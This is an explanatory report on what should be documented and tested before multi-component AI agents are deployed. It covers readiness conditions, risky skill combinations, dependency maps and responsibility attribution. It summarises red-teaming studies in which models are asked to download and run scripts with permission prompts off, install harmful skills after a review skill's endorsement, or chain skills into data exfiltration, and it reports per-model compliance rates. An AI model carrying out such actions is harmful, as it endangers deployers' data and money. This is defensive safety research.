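# What should be documented and tested before a multi-component AI agent is deployed

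## What is a multi-component agent, and what should be in place before it is deployed?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, booking travel or spending money. A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent needs other software to turn that text into actions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The notice concerns systems that make lasting changes outside themselves, so it excludes a chatbot that only answers questions from a set of documents.

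Lists of an agent's parts differ slightly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore regulator IMDA, has a section on an agent's core components. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a guide for companies entering the Singapore market, lists them as the model, its instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, and tools. For checking an agent, a more useful definition of a component is any part that somebody can supply, change or remove separately. Under this definition, a memory store, a payment tool and a skill are components, but planning is not, because it happens inside the model. A skill is an installable package of instructions, and often code, that gives an agent a new ability.

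A multi-component agent is an agent made of such parts, and nearly every agent in use is one. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that even a single agent can often count as a multi-component system. The parts frequently come from different companies. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research agenda for software services built from agents, lists six roles that may be involved in one agent's action: the user or organisation that delegates the task, the agent provider, the model provider, the tool or plug-in provider, the platform that orchestrates the parts, and the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use). One company may fill several of these roles.

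### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company wants software to handle routine supplier invoices, and it assembles an agent from six components.

| Component | What it does | What it can reach | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets the request and chooses each next step | Whatever the other components return to it | Model provider |
| Orchestrating software | Passes messages between the model and the rest, and carries out the steps | All the other components | Platform operator |
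| Invoice-reading skill | Extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account | The company's files | Skill author |
| Supplier-lookup skill | Checks the supplier against online registers | The internet | Skill author |
| Memory | Keeps notes on earlier purchases from one run to the next | Its own store | Platform operator |
| Payment tool | Sends money | The company's bank account | Platform operator |

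The company is the deployer. It chose the six components, all supplied by others, and connected them to its files and bank account. An employee in the accounts department uses the agent.

In an ordinary run, the employee uploads an invoice and asks the agent to deal with it. The model calls the invoice-reading skill, then the supplier-lookup skill, checks its memory for past dealings with the supplier, and uses the payment tool to pay the invoice. A run's trajectory is the full sequence of its states and actions.

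Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name but lists their own bank account. The invoice-reading skill extracts every field correctly, and the supplier-lookup skill correctly reports that the supplier exists. Memory returns a dozen earlier payments to the same supplier, which the model treats as evidence that the invoice is legitimate, and the payment tool sends $4,000. The account number on the invoice was never compared with the one used for earlier payments because no component was assigned that check.

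*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* describes harm of this kind, which arises from an interaction between a model, a tool, a goal and the circumstances, "none of which, in isolation, was defective or unauthorised". Examining the model more closely would not help much. In *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, a position paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argue that current methods of explaining AI systems account for individual model outputs but do not show how failures emerge from components interacting over time. Such a method might show that the model gave the payment history a lot of weight, but not whether the skill author, the platform operator or the company should have arranged for someone to check the account number.

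### The five conditions

Hu, Huang and colleagues took up that question in May 2026, in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. Provenance here means a record from which an investigator can work out which component, and which party behind it, contributed what to an outcome. Their paper contains a test for agents that are about to go into use, the "deployment readiness condition", and an agent meets it only if all five of these statements are true:

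1. Somebody has documented which components and parties causally depend on which others, at every level of the system.
2. Verification has covered every combination of components that has any chance of being active in the same run.
3. Every party has written down, for the parties downstream of it, its obligations and the limits within which it may intervene. The parties have also settled how much each kind of standard, such as regulation or professional practice, will count when they share out responsibility.
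4. People have rehearsed the plans for responding to an incident.
5. Tests with users have validated the procedure by which users give informed consent.

For the purchasing agent, the documentation would be a dependency map, a record of who and what can influence what. It would show that text from an invoice reaches the model, that the model's decision reaches the payment tool, and that whatever the model writes to memory today can affect a payment next month. "Every level" also includes parts within parts, such as a text-recognition library within the invoice-reading skill. This is hard to do because a map can look finished and still omit something. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) proves a related result about audits of record systems that start from the operator's own inventory. Nothing in the inventory can establish that it is complete, though a single omitted mechanism is enough to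 refute that claim.

Verification concerns what the components do together. The invoice-reading skill can open company files and the supplier-lookup skill can send queries to the internet. Either ability is harmless enough alone, but together they give a confidential file a way out of the company. Six components form 57 groupings of two or more, and one run that used all six would bring every grouping within the condition. (The model and the orchestrating software take part in every run, so the number of distinct line-ups is only sixteen. An agent with thirty skills would have no such luck.)

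This condition is ambiguous about what must be tested. In explaining compositional verification, Hu and colleagues ask the tester to measure how a new component shifts each party's causal share in a possible harm, so that attribution stays possible as the system grows. A plainly dangerous combination could pass such a test if it was clear how much each party contributed to the danger. A deployer presumably wants to know first whether the combination is safe, and the condition protects nobody unless it covers that as well.

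Hu and colleagues call the written statements of obligations and limits "responsibility envelopes". In theirs, the skill author might warn that the invoice-reading skill extracts account numbers but does not authenticate them. The platform operator might state how quickly it can freeze payments, and at whose request. Stack Overflow's *From capabilities to responsibilities* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has authority to do. In its finance example, an agent able to execute share trades has authority to trade only up to $50,000 per order, only in highly liquid shares, and with a maximum daily drawdown of 2%. Similarly, the payment tool can send money, but its authority could be limited to paying up to $5,000 per invoice, and only to accounts that the company has paid before, a limit that would have stopped the fraudulent payment. According to Stack Overflow, developers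 often handle the gap between ability and authority just by telling the model in the prompt to be careful.

An incident response plan for the purchasing agent would specify who suspends the payment tool, calls the bank, preserves the record of the run and informs the skill author. The condition is met only when the people named in the plan have practised it. An automated test of the software would not count.

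The consent condition would require the company to show that employees who accept the agent's terms understand what they are accepting, for instance that the agent can pay an invoice without asking them again. A click on "I agree" is not evidence that they understand. The condition mentions only users, so it protects the employee but not the supplier whose name the fraudster used.

### Why these five

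Hu and colleagues want everything on this list for the same reason, which is to make it possible to assign responsibility after a harm. They object that people talk a great deal about responsible AI, but no current framework for building agents produces the records needed to do this. They argue that responsibility must have three properties to be useful in practice.

It must be quantifiable, so that an investigator can estimate each party's causal contribution, or roughly how much less likely the harm would have been without that party's decisions. It must be traceable, so the records must show what happened at each step and what each party could have known at the time. It must also be open to intervention, so that somebody can interrupt a run before it does something irreversible. In the fraud case, an investigator would need to estimate how much the missing account check contributed and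 show whether the platform operator knew that the skill did no authentication, and somebody would need a way to hold the payment before it went out.

Hu and colleagues divide the work into four layers, each relying on the one before. At the design layer, developers set out the causal structure of the system. At the engineering layer, they build the recording, monitoring and verification that this structure requires. At the deployment layer, people judge what each party could foresee, what authority it had and what it owed to others, because software cannot make these judgements for them. The experience layer covers the agent's effects on its users over a long time and across a whole population.

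The readiness condition belongs to the deployment layer, but much of it is a check that the earlier layers were not skipped. Developers produce the dependency map in the design layer. Hu and colleagues argue that they should build it in from the start because nobody can reliably reconstruct causes from raw logs afterwards. Verification is engineering work, and it requires the map, since a tester who does not know that invoice text can reach the payment tool has no reason to test the two together.

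Responsibility envelopes draw on both layers. The skill author cannot say anything useful about the risk to payments without knowing that the skill's output leads to payments, and the company cannot hold the author to a promise unless the execution records show whether the author kept it. A rehearsal depends on monitoring that raises the alarm, a stop mechanism that acts before the money has gone, and envelopes that specify who may use that mechanism.

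Consent comes at the end of the chain. The employee can understand only those risks that somebody has already identified, so a company that neglected its map and its verification would be testing whether users understand an incomplete warning. Hu and colleagues attach a consequence to this: users carry a share of responsibility only if they received meaningful information about the risk beforehand. (The paper gives the order of the layers in general terms. The particular links for rehearsal and consent are an inference from it, though not a bold one.)

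The condition does not catch harms that build up gradually, with no single event that anyone would report. The experience layer exists because of these harms. For example, if the purchasing agent's memory made it favour familiar suppliers, the company might find after two years that its employees no longer considered any others, even though each purchase had been reasonable and the agent had met all five conditions when it was deployed. Detecting this would require comparing the employees' choices with those they would have made without the agent.

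### What standing the definition has

The readiness condition is a proposal that one research group argues for in a position paper. It is not a standard or a law. In 2025 Hu and colleagues from the same group, based at the universities of Liverpool and Southampton, had already called for responsibility across an agent system's whole life, supported by "quantifiable, verifiable, and traceable metrics". They rated one application in each of ten fields, from software development to financial trading, on how fully it dealt with four concerns. By their own rating, none of the ten had any security safeguards, and seven did nothing about uncertainty. Those ratings show why the group thought something was missing, but they are not evidence that the five conditions would provide it.

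The 2026 paper does report an experiment, but on a narrower question. Hu and colleagues ran monitoring programs on recorded agent runs from four benchmarks, including WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, and TAU2Bench, where they handle customer service conversations. Each monitor read a run up to a given step and scored the chance that the run was about to fail. The trained monitors did substantially better than chance, and better than a language model that judged the same partial runs without such training. This is useful evidence for the engineering layer because it suggests that warnings can sometimes come early enough to act on.

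But the monitors were predicting task failure, which is different from harm. On TAU2Bench, one of the three warning signs was the agent refusing or handing over a request that the rules did not allow, such as adding insurance after a booking, and some of those refusals may have been right. Hu and colleagues also assign responsibility for particular warning signs on WebArena. For example, they trace an ill-aimed search query to a skill developer who failed to specify the limits of retrieval. This illustrates how one might reason from the records, but the experiment does not test whether the assignment is correct. Hu and colleagues also do not compare agents that meet the readiness condition with agents that do not, so their results can't show whether meeting it reduces harm.

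Some of what the condition requires is still unsettled research. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists as future work models that would identify the actors behind an agent, the decisions each controls, and the points at which a duty to monitor or compensate passes from one to another. A responsibility envelope needs most of this information. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a survey that rated the field's measures of execution provenance as only proposed, with no agreed definitions and no adopted way of evaluating them. Two companies could therefore both claim to have documented their agents' causal dependencies and mean different things. The term "readiness" is also unsettled. *READY or Not* (2026), for example, uses it for a scheme built around reliability, human oversight and cost.

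The definition has drawn little response so far. As of early October 2026, there is no known revised version or published reply, and the only known citation is in *Operational Identity*. Case lists the paper there among recent arguments for better records of what agents do, alongside proposals for tamper-evident audit trails, but does not test it.

The law does not yet fill the gap either. The European Union's AI Act contains duties on technical documentation, record-keeping and transparency that overlap with the first condition. These were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recounts that an amending regulation of July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and that the legislators explained that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The purchasing agent would probably fall outside the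 high-risk list anyway, in which case its deployer could ignore those duties even after that date.

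## How often do components that pass on their own become unsafe together?

A simple rule against leaks might forbid any single skill from both reading files and sending data over the network. The purchasing agent's invoice-reading and supplier-lookup skills would both pass, because each has only one of the two abilities, but an agent with both skills could still read files and send their contents over the network.

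A reviewer who checks skills one at a time and applies the rule correctly will approve two skills that each pass alone but are unsafe together. A mathematical proof shows that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe, but it doesn't establish how common such cases are.

### Counting risky pairs in a registry

Wang, Qian and colleagues tried to count skills that pass on their own but become unsafe together in *When Safe Skills Collide* (June 2026). Their study, SkillReact, covers ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills. They attempted to download all 5,128 entries their crawler found and obtained 1,520. Most of the download failures they later investigated came from faults in their own software, so the sample is probably not skewed towards dangerous skills, though they can't rule out a skew.

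A program then searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data out, using credentials and starting other programs. Wang and colleagues treated ten combinations of these as forbidden. For example, they labelled the combination of reading files and sending data out "data exfiltration". They labelled the combination of network access, writing files and starting programs a "dropper", which is software that downloads a malicious program, saves it and runs it.

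More than half of the skills (869) matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, forming 211,575 possible pairs. The program pooled each pair's capabilities and checked the ten combinations again. It flagged 47,075 pairs (22.25%), nearly three quarters of which matched data exfiltration.

That 22% is much too high as an estimate of danger, because the program detected capabilities crudely. It counted a skill as having network access if the code contained a web address or the instructions contained the phrase "call an API". When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, it agreed with the program about file reading barely more often than expected by chance.

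Wang and colleagues therefore audited a sample of 200 hits, 20 for each forbidden combination. A hit is one pair matching one combination, so a pair that matches three combinations counts as three hits. The flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits in total. Two language models judged every hit in the sample, then a human auditor who could see both judgements made the final decision. A hit counted as a real risk if both skills had the capabilities attributed to them and the harm was plausible. After weighting for how common each combination was, 18.2% of hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

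This estimate rests on few cases. Data exfiltration makes up 43% of all hits, and the auditor confirmed only two of the 20 such hits in the sample. One more confirmation would have raised the overall figure by about two percentage points. The auditor also never overruled the two models when they agreed, and 23 of the 39 confirmed risks came from the 41 cases where the models disagreed. The estimate therefore depends heavily on one person's judgement, and nobody has measured whether a second auditor would reach the same verdicts.

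A deployer wants to know what share of pairs is risky. If 18.2% of the 78,878 hits are real, there are about 14,356 real hits. If each belonged to a different pair, 6.78% of all 211,575 pairs would be risky, and the share can't be higher unless the 18.2% is too low. Wang and colleagues multiply 18.2% by the 22.25% of pairs that the program flagged to get a single estimate of 4.05%, or roughly 8,600 pairs.

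The multiplication assumes that the hits on a given pair are either all real or all false, and that pairs with many hits are no more likely to be risky than pairs with one. There is reason to doubt the second assumption. A pair that can use credentials, read files and send data out matches three combinations at once, so real hits may well cluster in the same pairs. At three real hits per risky pair, the share would fall to about 2.3%. So 4% is a reasonable middle figure, but Wang and colleagues are right not to call it a minimum.

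Even at a rate of a few per cent, an agent with ten skills, and therefore 45 pairs, would have about two risky pairs on average if its skills were drawn at random from the 651 that passed. In practice, people don't choose skills at random, and an agent may also have some of the 869 skills that failed on their own.

### Does the model act on a risky combination?

A risky pair only makes a harmful act possible, and the model still has to carry it out. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model would do so with the dropper combination. They put the text of two real skills into the model's instructions, gave it a command line with permission prompts switched off, and directly asked it to download and run a script.

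In April 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, attempted this in all 39 trials, although in three it issued only the download. A rerun with stricter isolation gave three Claude models nine trials each. Haiku 4.5 issued the full command every time, Opus 4.7 (accessed in May 2026) issued only the download in eight trials and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Of six models from other developers, three, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, complied in all nine trials. Qwen3.7 Max complied fully in one, the fewest of the six.

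The ranking also depended on how the researchers presented the task. In another set of trials, they described the capabilities abstractly instead of showing real skills. Sonnet 4.6 made the most attempts, 10 out of 27, while Haiku 4.5 made four. These models were current in the spring of 2026, but Anthropic has since released Opus 5, so none of the rates necessarily describes what agents do now.

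Wang and colleagues then ran a control in which they kept the request the same and changed only the skills in the prompt. They ran it three times on each of the six models from other developers.

| Skills in the prompt | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
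| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance with harmful requests was highest with no skills installed, and it was no higher with the risky pair of skills than with an unrelated pair. This is good evidence against the idea that having a dangerous combination makes a model more willing to carry out a harmful request. Wang and colleagues conclude that the skills determine which actions are possible, while whether they are taken depends on the model.

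But the control tests only whether the models are willing to cause harm. The six models had no tools and replied only in text, so no skill could have given them the ability to act. The Claude models had a command line from the start and could have downloaded and run the script without any skills. To test whether combining skills makes a harm possible, an experimenter would have to remove the command line and let the model access files and the network only through the skills.

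The request was also explicit, whereas the worry with the purchasing agent is that a confidential file leaves the company without any employee asking for that. Wang and colleagues ran 27 trials with an injected instruction instead of an open request, and no model acted on it. That is mildly reassuring, but the trials did not cover leaks that are a by-product of ordinary work. The control also omitted Haiku 4.5, the model with the most alarming result, so the skills may have affected that model.

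### Runs with one skill and with both

A second study from June 2026, *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, looked more directly at what changes when skills work together. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built simulated environments and counted a run as harmful only if something in the environment changed, so a run in which the model only described a dangerous action did not count.

The first set of 150 cases paired a skill that finds things with a skill that acts on them. For example, one skill might list the devices on a network and the other might change device settings. Nine models ran each case five times under each condition. No runs were harmful with only the finding skill, and 1.4% were harmful with only the acting skill. With both skills, the rate of harmful runs averaged 33.6%.

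The contrast follows largely from the scoring. A run counted as harmful only if the acting skill changed the same target that the finding skill had discovered, so a run with only one skill could hardly ever count. Comparing results under different instructions is more informative. The rate was 33.6% when the instructions described an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to chain the skills, and it rose only to 35.9% when Xie and colleagues spelled out the chain. Models that were going to connect the two skills mostly did so without being told. Rates also varied widely by model, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek V4.

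In another set of cases, the control condition could itself have produced the unsafe result. Xie and colleagues gave each of five models 401 opportunities to install a harmful skill. On average, the models installed it 1.1% of the time when the request came alone and 83.9% of the time when a review skill had endorsed it first. Opus 4.5, the model that never completed a harmful chain in the ordinary-task condition, installed the harmful skill in all 401 endorsed trials. A model that always resists one kind of unsafe combination can therefore fail on another, so a deployer can't infer much from a single good result.

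These are less clearly cases of safe components becoming unsafe together. The skill on offer was harmful, and a review skill that approves a harmful skill is itself defective. A tester could have discovered this by running the review skill alone on a few harmful examples.

In the last part of the study, ten models decided whether to approve 118 risky requests in fields such as finance, privacy and human resources. They approved 15.7% after reading unrelated material, 27.0% after reading an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% after an earlier skill had supplied strongly worded advice. Xie and colleagues present the rise from 15.7% to 27.0% as evidence of composition risk, but the 27.0% condition involved no earlier skill. On the 52 cases that also included an earlier skill reporting plain findings, the models approved 18.4% of requests after those findings and 35.1% after the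 task description alone. Most of the effect seems to come from relevant context of any kind.

Both June studies also used cases chosen or built to expose danger. Their rates show that models differ and that some combinations matter, but not how often a deployed agent will cause harm.

### Failures without an attacker

Skills can also interfere with each other when every author meant well and no request is harmful. The best evidence comes from *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed the skills that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would load in 20,947 public code repositories. Nearly one in four installed skills had another skill for the same job in the same project. Often nobody had chosen the pair, because projects copy whole collections of skills, and plug-ins install several at once.

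Yan and colleagues then ran 312 pairs of skills on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, testing each skill alone, both together, and the original with an unrelated skill. Adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated one reduced it by 5.9, so about 14 points of the loss come from the similarity. The agents completed just as many tasks as before, so a test that checks only task completion would miss this loss.

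The behaviour people had installed the skill for got worse. In one project, a skill for saving progress notes forbade any change to the project's version history. A similar skill had no such ban, and when both were present, the agent used that one and changed the history. In runs where the similar skill replaced the original, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used only 0.9% of the time.

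On their own, the original skills produced 57.3% of the distinctive behaviours that Yan and colleagues checked. Adding a similar skill lowered this by a modest 2.6 points on average, or by 5.6 points for behaviours that only the original specified. Most of these behaviours are matters of format or procedure, so losing one is usually a nuisance, but a safeguard could be lost in the same way. Suppose the company adds an instruction to its invoice-reading skill to stop whenever a supplier's account number has changed. An employee later installs a bundle of office skills that includes another invoice reader without that instruction. On some runs the agent will use the second reader, pay an invoice whose account number has changed, and report success.

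Having the model read both skills does not solve the problem either. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) wrote 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as commit messages and bug reports, and gave the model both skills in a pair. Each skill had six rules that a program could check. The seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, followed 93 to 99% of a skill's rules when given that skill alone, and 61 to 62% when also given another skill for the same job. Adding an unrelated skill made no difference.

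Only one rule in each skill contradicted a rule in the other, so the models could have followed most of the rules they dropped. In 45 to 78% of outputs, the model followed every rule found only in one skill and dropped every rule found only in the other. This happened mainly because the models imitated the worked example at the end of each skill. Telling them which skill had priority did not make them follow the dropped rules. Merging the two skills into one file, with a single example that satisfied both, raised compliance with the compatible rules to 96 to 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the merged files, and weaker models wrote worse ones. The experiment used artificial skills and older models, but it isolates the cause better than a study of real projects can.

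Skills help on the whole. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 pairings of a model with agent software on 87 tasks, with and without carefully chosen skills. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but results got worse on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Some skills led the agent to a needlessly heavy method or away from a better one of its own, and others made it depend on software it could not debug. A single skill can cause any of these problems, so the 13 tasks are not evidence of skills conflicting with each other.

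Another result in the study is weak evidence that skills can clash. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Li and colleagues suggest that extra material may create overhead or conflicting guidance. However, the groups contained different tasks, and those with four or more skills may have been harder to help with. Running the same task with one skill, then two, then four would show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues leave the study of composition to future work.

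Their skills also came from the top quarter for quality, and each task came with suitable ones. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence for the benefit of skills comes from hand-picked ones, whereas a deployed agent must choose from whatever is installed. Choosing gets harder as the library grows. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Wei in which expanding a library of helpful skills to 202 lowered the success rate by 21 points on average. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that models chose the right skill less often as a library grew towards 200 skills.

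In *Skill-Use* (2026), the main drop came much earlier, between one skill and ten, and the most common mistake was calling no skill. For the purchasing agent, a rule written inside a skill would give no protection on runs where the model does not open that skill.

Nearly all of these experiments concern skills within one agent. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to several agents working together. The figures also provide little evidence about memory or payment tools.

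### Checking combinations at installation

Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever someone installs a skill. It adds the new skill's capabilities to the pooled capabilities of those already installed, then looks for forbidden combinations that this completes. If any of these is critical, such as a dropper, the check blocks the installation. If the combinations are less severe, it gives a warning, and if there are none, it allows the installation. A separate report lists each installed skill that forms a forbidden pair with the new one, along with the text that led to the finding. The check and the report both take less than a millisecond on the full collection of 1,520 skills.

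If the company installed the supplier-lookup skill after the invoice-reading skill, the check would correctly flag possible data exfiltration. It could not flag the fraud, because spending money is not one of the eight capabilities. It also would not detect two invoice readers with different safety rules.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In the audit, only 5 to 25% of the sampled hits for the five critical combinations were real risks, so a check that blocks on them would often refuse a harmless skill. The installation check also misses risks once the agent has a skill that can both read files and use the network. The agent then already has the capabilities needed for data exfiltration, so the check does not flag later skills that open another route for a leak. The pair report would still list each new pair, but someone would have to read it.

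Wang and colleagues also suggest limiting what skills can share while the agent runs, for instance by asking the user to confirm whenever data passes from a file-reading skill to an unrelated one with network access. The purchasing agent passes data this way on every ordinary run, since it must read a supplier's name from an invoice before looking the supplier up. An employee who sees the same question with every invoice will probably stop reading it, so the company would do better to let the lookup skill send only a supplier's name.

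## What must a dependency map show, and how far can it explain a failure?

The supplier-lookup skill needs only a supplier's name, but the company will not think to limit the skill's input to that unless it knows that invoice text can reach it. The code of the two skills does not show this connection, because neither calls the other. The language model reads the invoice-reading skill's output and writes the query for the lookup skill, and the amount of invoice text it includes can vary from run to run.

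An inventory of the agent lists its parts. A dependency graph also shows which parts call or require which others. A causal graph shows which parts change what others do, whether or not there is a call between them.

| Record | What it contains | An entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Parts, versions and suppliers | Invoice-reading skill, version 2.3, from the skill author |
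| Dependency graph | Which part calls or requires which | The invoice-reading skill calls a text-recognition library |
| Causal graph | Which part, if it changed, would change another | A different account number on the invoice sends the payment elsewhere |

The first readiness condition asks for the causal graph, which Hu and colleagues describe as points joined by links.

A dependency graph is a poor substitute for testing, since it can miss influences and show ones that do not exist. Installing a second invoice reader may make the agent use the first one less, even though neither calls the other. Yan and colleagues found this effect with similar skills. The graph may also show a link to the supplier-lookup skill because the agent calls it on every run, even if the agent pays the invoice whatever the answer is. To find out which parts affect others, a tester has to change one part, keep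 the rest fixed and see what else changes. This takes many runs because the model's choices vary.

### A map of the purchasing agent

Suppose the platform operator stores one company login that both the invoice-reading skill and the payment tool use. A map of the agent might then look like this.

| Part | Party behind it | What it can change | What the effect also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice text | Whoever sends the invoice | The account the model decides to pay | A reader that passes the number on without a warning |
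| Text-recognition library | A company the skill author chose | The amount and account number the reader returns | Nobody comparing them with the original |
| Invoice-reading skill | Skill author | What the model believes about the invoice | The model choosing this skill |
| Supplier-lookup skill | Skill author | The model's trust in the supplier, and what leaves the company | For a leak, file contents already in the model's context |
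| Language model | Model provider | Every later step, and what goes into memory | Orchestrating software that carries out its requests |
| Orchestrating software | Platform operator | Which requests go through, and in what form | A request from the model |
| Memory | Platform operator | Payments in later runs | A later invoice from the same supplier |
| Shared login | The company, which issued it | Access to both the files and the bank account | A component or person that holds it |
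| Payment tool | Platform operator | The company's bank balance | A request from the model and a valid login |

An ordinary inventory would probably omit the invoice text, through which the fraud enters, and the login, which two components share even though they exchange no data. A thief who obtains the login from the invoice reader can also reach the bank account. Cancelling it in an emergency would stop the payments, but also the reading of invoices.

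Memory and the model affect each other, which creates a loop in the map. Causal graphs usually don't allow loops, so the map needs separate points for memory before and after each run. A single name in the table's second column also doesn't settle who is responsible for a bad note, because the platform operator maintains the memory store but the model writes the notes.

The last column is there because simple arrows cannot show that an effect needs two components at once. Suppose a confidential file leaks only if one skill reads it and another sends it out. The graph would show an arrow from each skill to the leak. It would look the same if either skill could leak the file on its own, but preventing the leak would then require removing both skills instead of just one. If each component is either on or off, there are ten different rules by which a result can depend on both, and all ten are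 drawn as the same two arrows.

One solution is to add a junction marked "both", with the two arrows going in and one coming out. Engineers use such junctions in fault trees, which are diagrams of how a system can fail. Hu and colleagues specify only points and links, although most of the harms that motivate their paper involve components acting together. There are too many possible sets of components to draw a junction for each, so the choice of which to include depends on verification.

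### What the available formats record

Companies already exchange software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of a program's components. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two formats as widely adopted, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP.

The CycloneDX and SPDX formats can both hold more than a list of components. According to CycloneDX, its files can record direct and indirect dependencies, the outside services a program calls, and what kind of data flows in each direction. They can also mark part of an inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown. SPDX has had profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0, and in January SPDX (2026) announced a first release candidate of version 3.1, which extends the format to services and operations.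 Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, counts 76 types of relationship between entries, up from 59. These fields may still be left empty, however. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026), who present a tool for generating such inventories in *AIGen*, say that practical software for doing this automatically is scarce.

Governments have also begun to say what an AI inventory should contain. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance that includes a field for data flows between components, including outside services and messages between agents. This field would capture the path from the invoice reader through the model to the payment tool. The dependency field records only that one piece of software includes another or largely derives from it. A company could fill in both fields without learning whether a wrong account number changes the payment. The group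 considered a field for an AI system's autonomy but left it out, noting that countries may address this differently.

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) argue that existing inventories omit what an agent is allowed to do. Their format has fields for tool permissions, credentials, memory and human approval. On a list of 16 capabilities, they give ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs) 1 point, AI bills of materials 1.5, machine-learning bills of materials 2, and their own format 14.

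These scores overstate the gap. Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 capabilities, and they scored 13 of them as fully present in their own format and entirely absent from the others. They give ordinary SBOMs no credit for describing tools, although CycloneDX can record an outside service's address, login requirements and data flows. But part of the gap is real. CycloneDX has announced that version 2.0, due in autumn 2026, will add records of which tools an agent may call, where it needs human approval and what it has actually done.

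Two other proposals cover particular components. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) generates an inventory of skills, with the permissions each one declares and the other skills it requires. This would help with the invoice reader if its author declared all of these. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes including prompts, tool servers and a hash of the agent's initial memory. The hash, a short fingerprint computed from data, would identify the memory at the start but not after the agent had processed a month of invoices.

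In the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, an agent card lists an agent's name, provider, network address, skills and login requirements so that other agents can find and call it. A company that uses an outside agent can learn from the card what the agent offers, but not which model, memory or tools it uses.

An audit trail records what happened after the setup described in an agent's inventories and cards. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a chronological record of both technical events, such as a changed prompt, and human decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a control, including who made each decision and why. For the purchasing agent, it could show that the platform operator switched off an account check in March and who agreed to it.

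Each entry in such a trail contains a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, the hashes no longer match. Companies that want to keep their logs private can publish a signed reference to an entry, along with a few harmless details, so that an auditor can link records across companies.

The hashes protect only what somebody recorded, and a person who controls the whole file can edit an entry and recompute every hash after it. Signatures and outside timestamps make this harder. Ojewale and colleagues suggest both, but their demonstration software uses only hashes. They also acknowledge a more basic limit, that an audit trail shows the order of events "but not causal explanation".

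The EU's AI Act requires some of what a dependency map contains, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider must draw up technical documentation before placing such a system on the market. The documentation must explain how the software components "build on or feed into each other", how the system interacts with outside software, and how the provider used or modified third-party tools and pre-trained systems. It must also cover testing, risk management and human oversight. Article 12 separately requires automatic logging.

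These duties are delayed until December 2027 for Annex III uses, but providers of general-purpose models have had their own documentation duties since August 2025, including a duty to inform companies that build on their models. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the G7 inventory could help with some obligations under the Act. Full compliance would produce a description of the architecture, but it would not require anyone to measure how much one component changes the risk from another.

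### How much did each party contribute?

Hu and colleagues write a party's causal contribution as κ (kappa):

κ = Pr[harm | trajectory] − Pr[harm | trajectory without the party's decisions]

Hu and colleagues ask for a "role-preserving" change, which removes or neutralises the skill author's relevant decisions but lets the skill still do its job. Other conditions stay fixed where that makes sense. Deleting the invoice-reading skill instead would prevent the fraud, but only because the agent could not read any invoices.

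They don't define "neutral", and the definition can determine the result. The skill author's contribution may be large if the neutral reader flags every new account number, but close to zero if it is a typical reader that flags nothing.

Suppose a fraudulent invoice has just arrived, and an investigator estimates a 0.30 probability that the run will end in a loss. (If the run had finished and the money were gone, the probability would be 1.) The estimates below are invented.

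| Party whose decisions are neutralised | Probability of harm | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Skill author | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Platform operator | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model provider | 0.28 | 0.02 |

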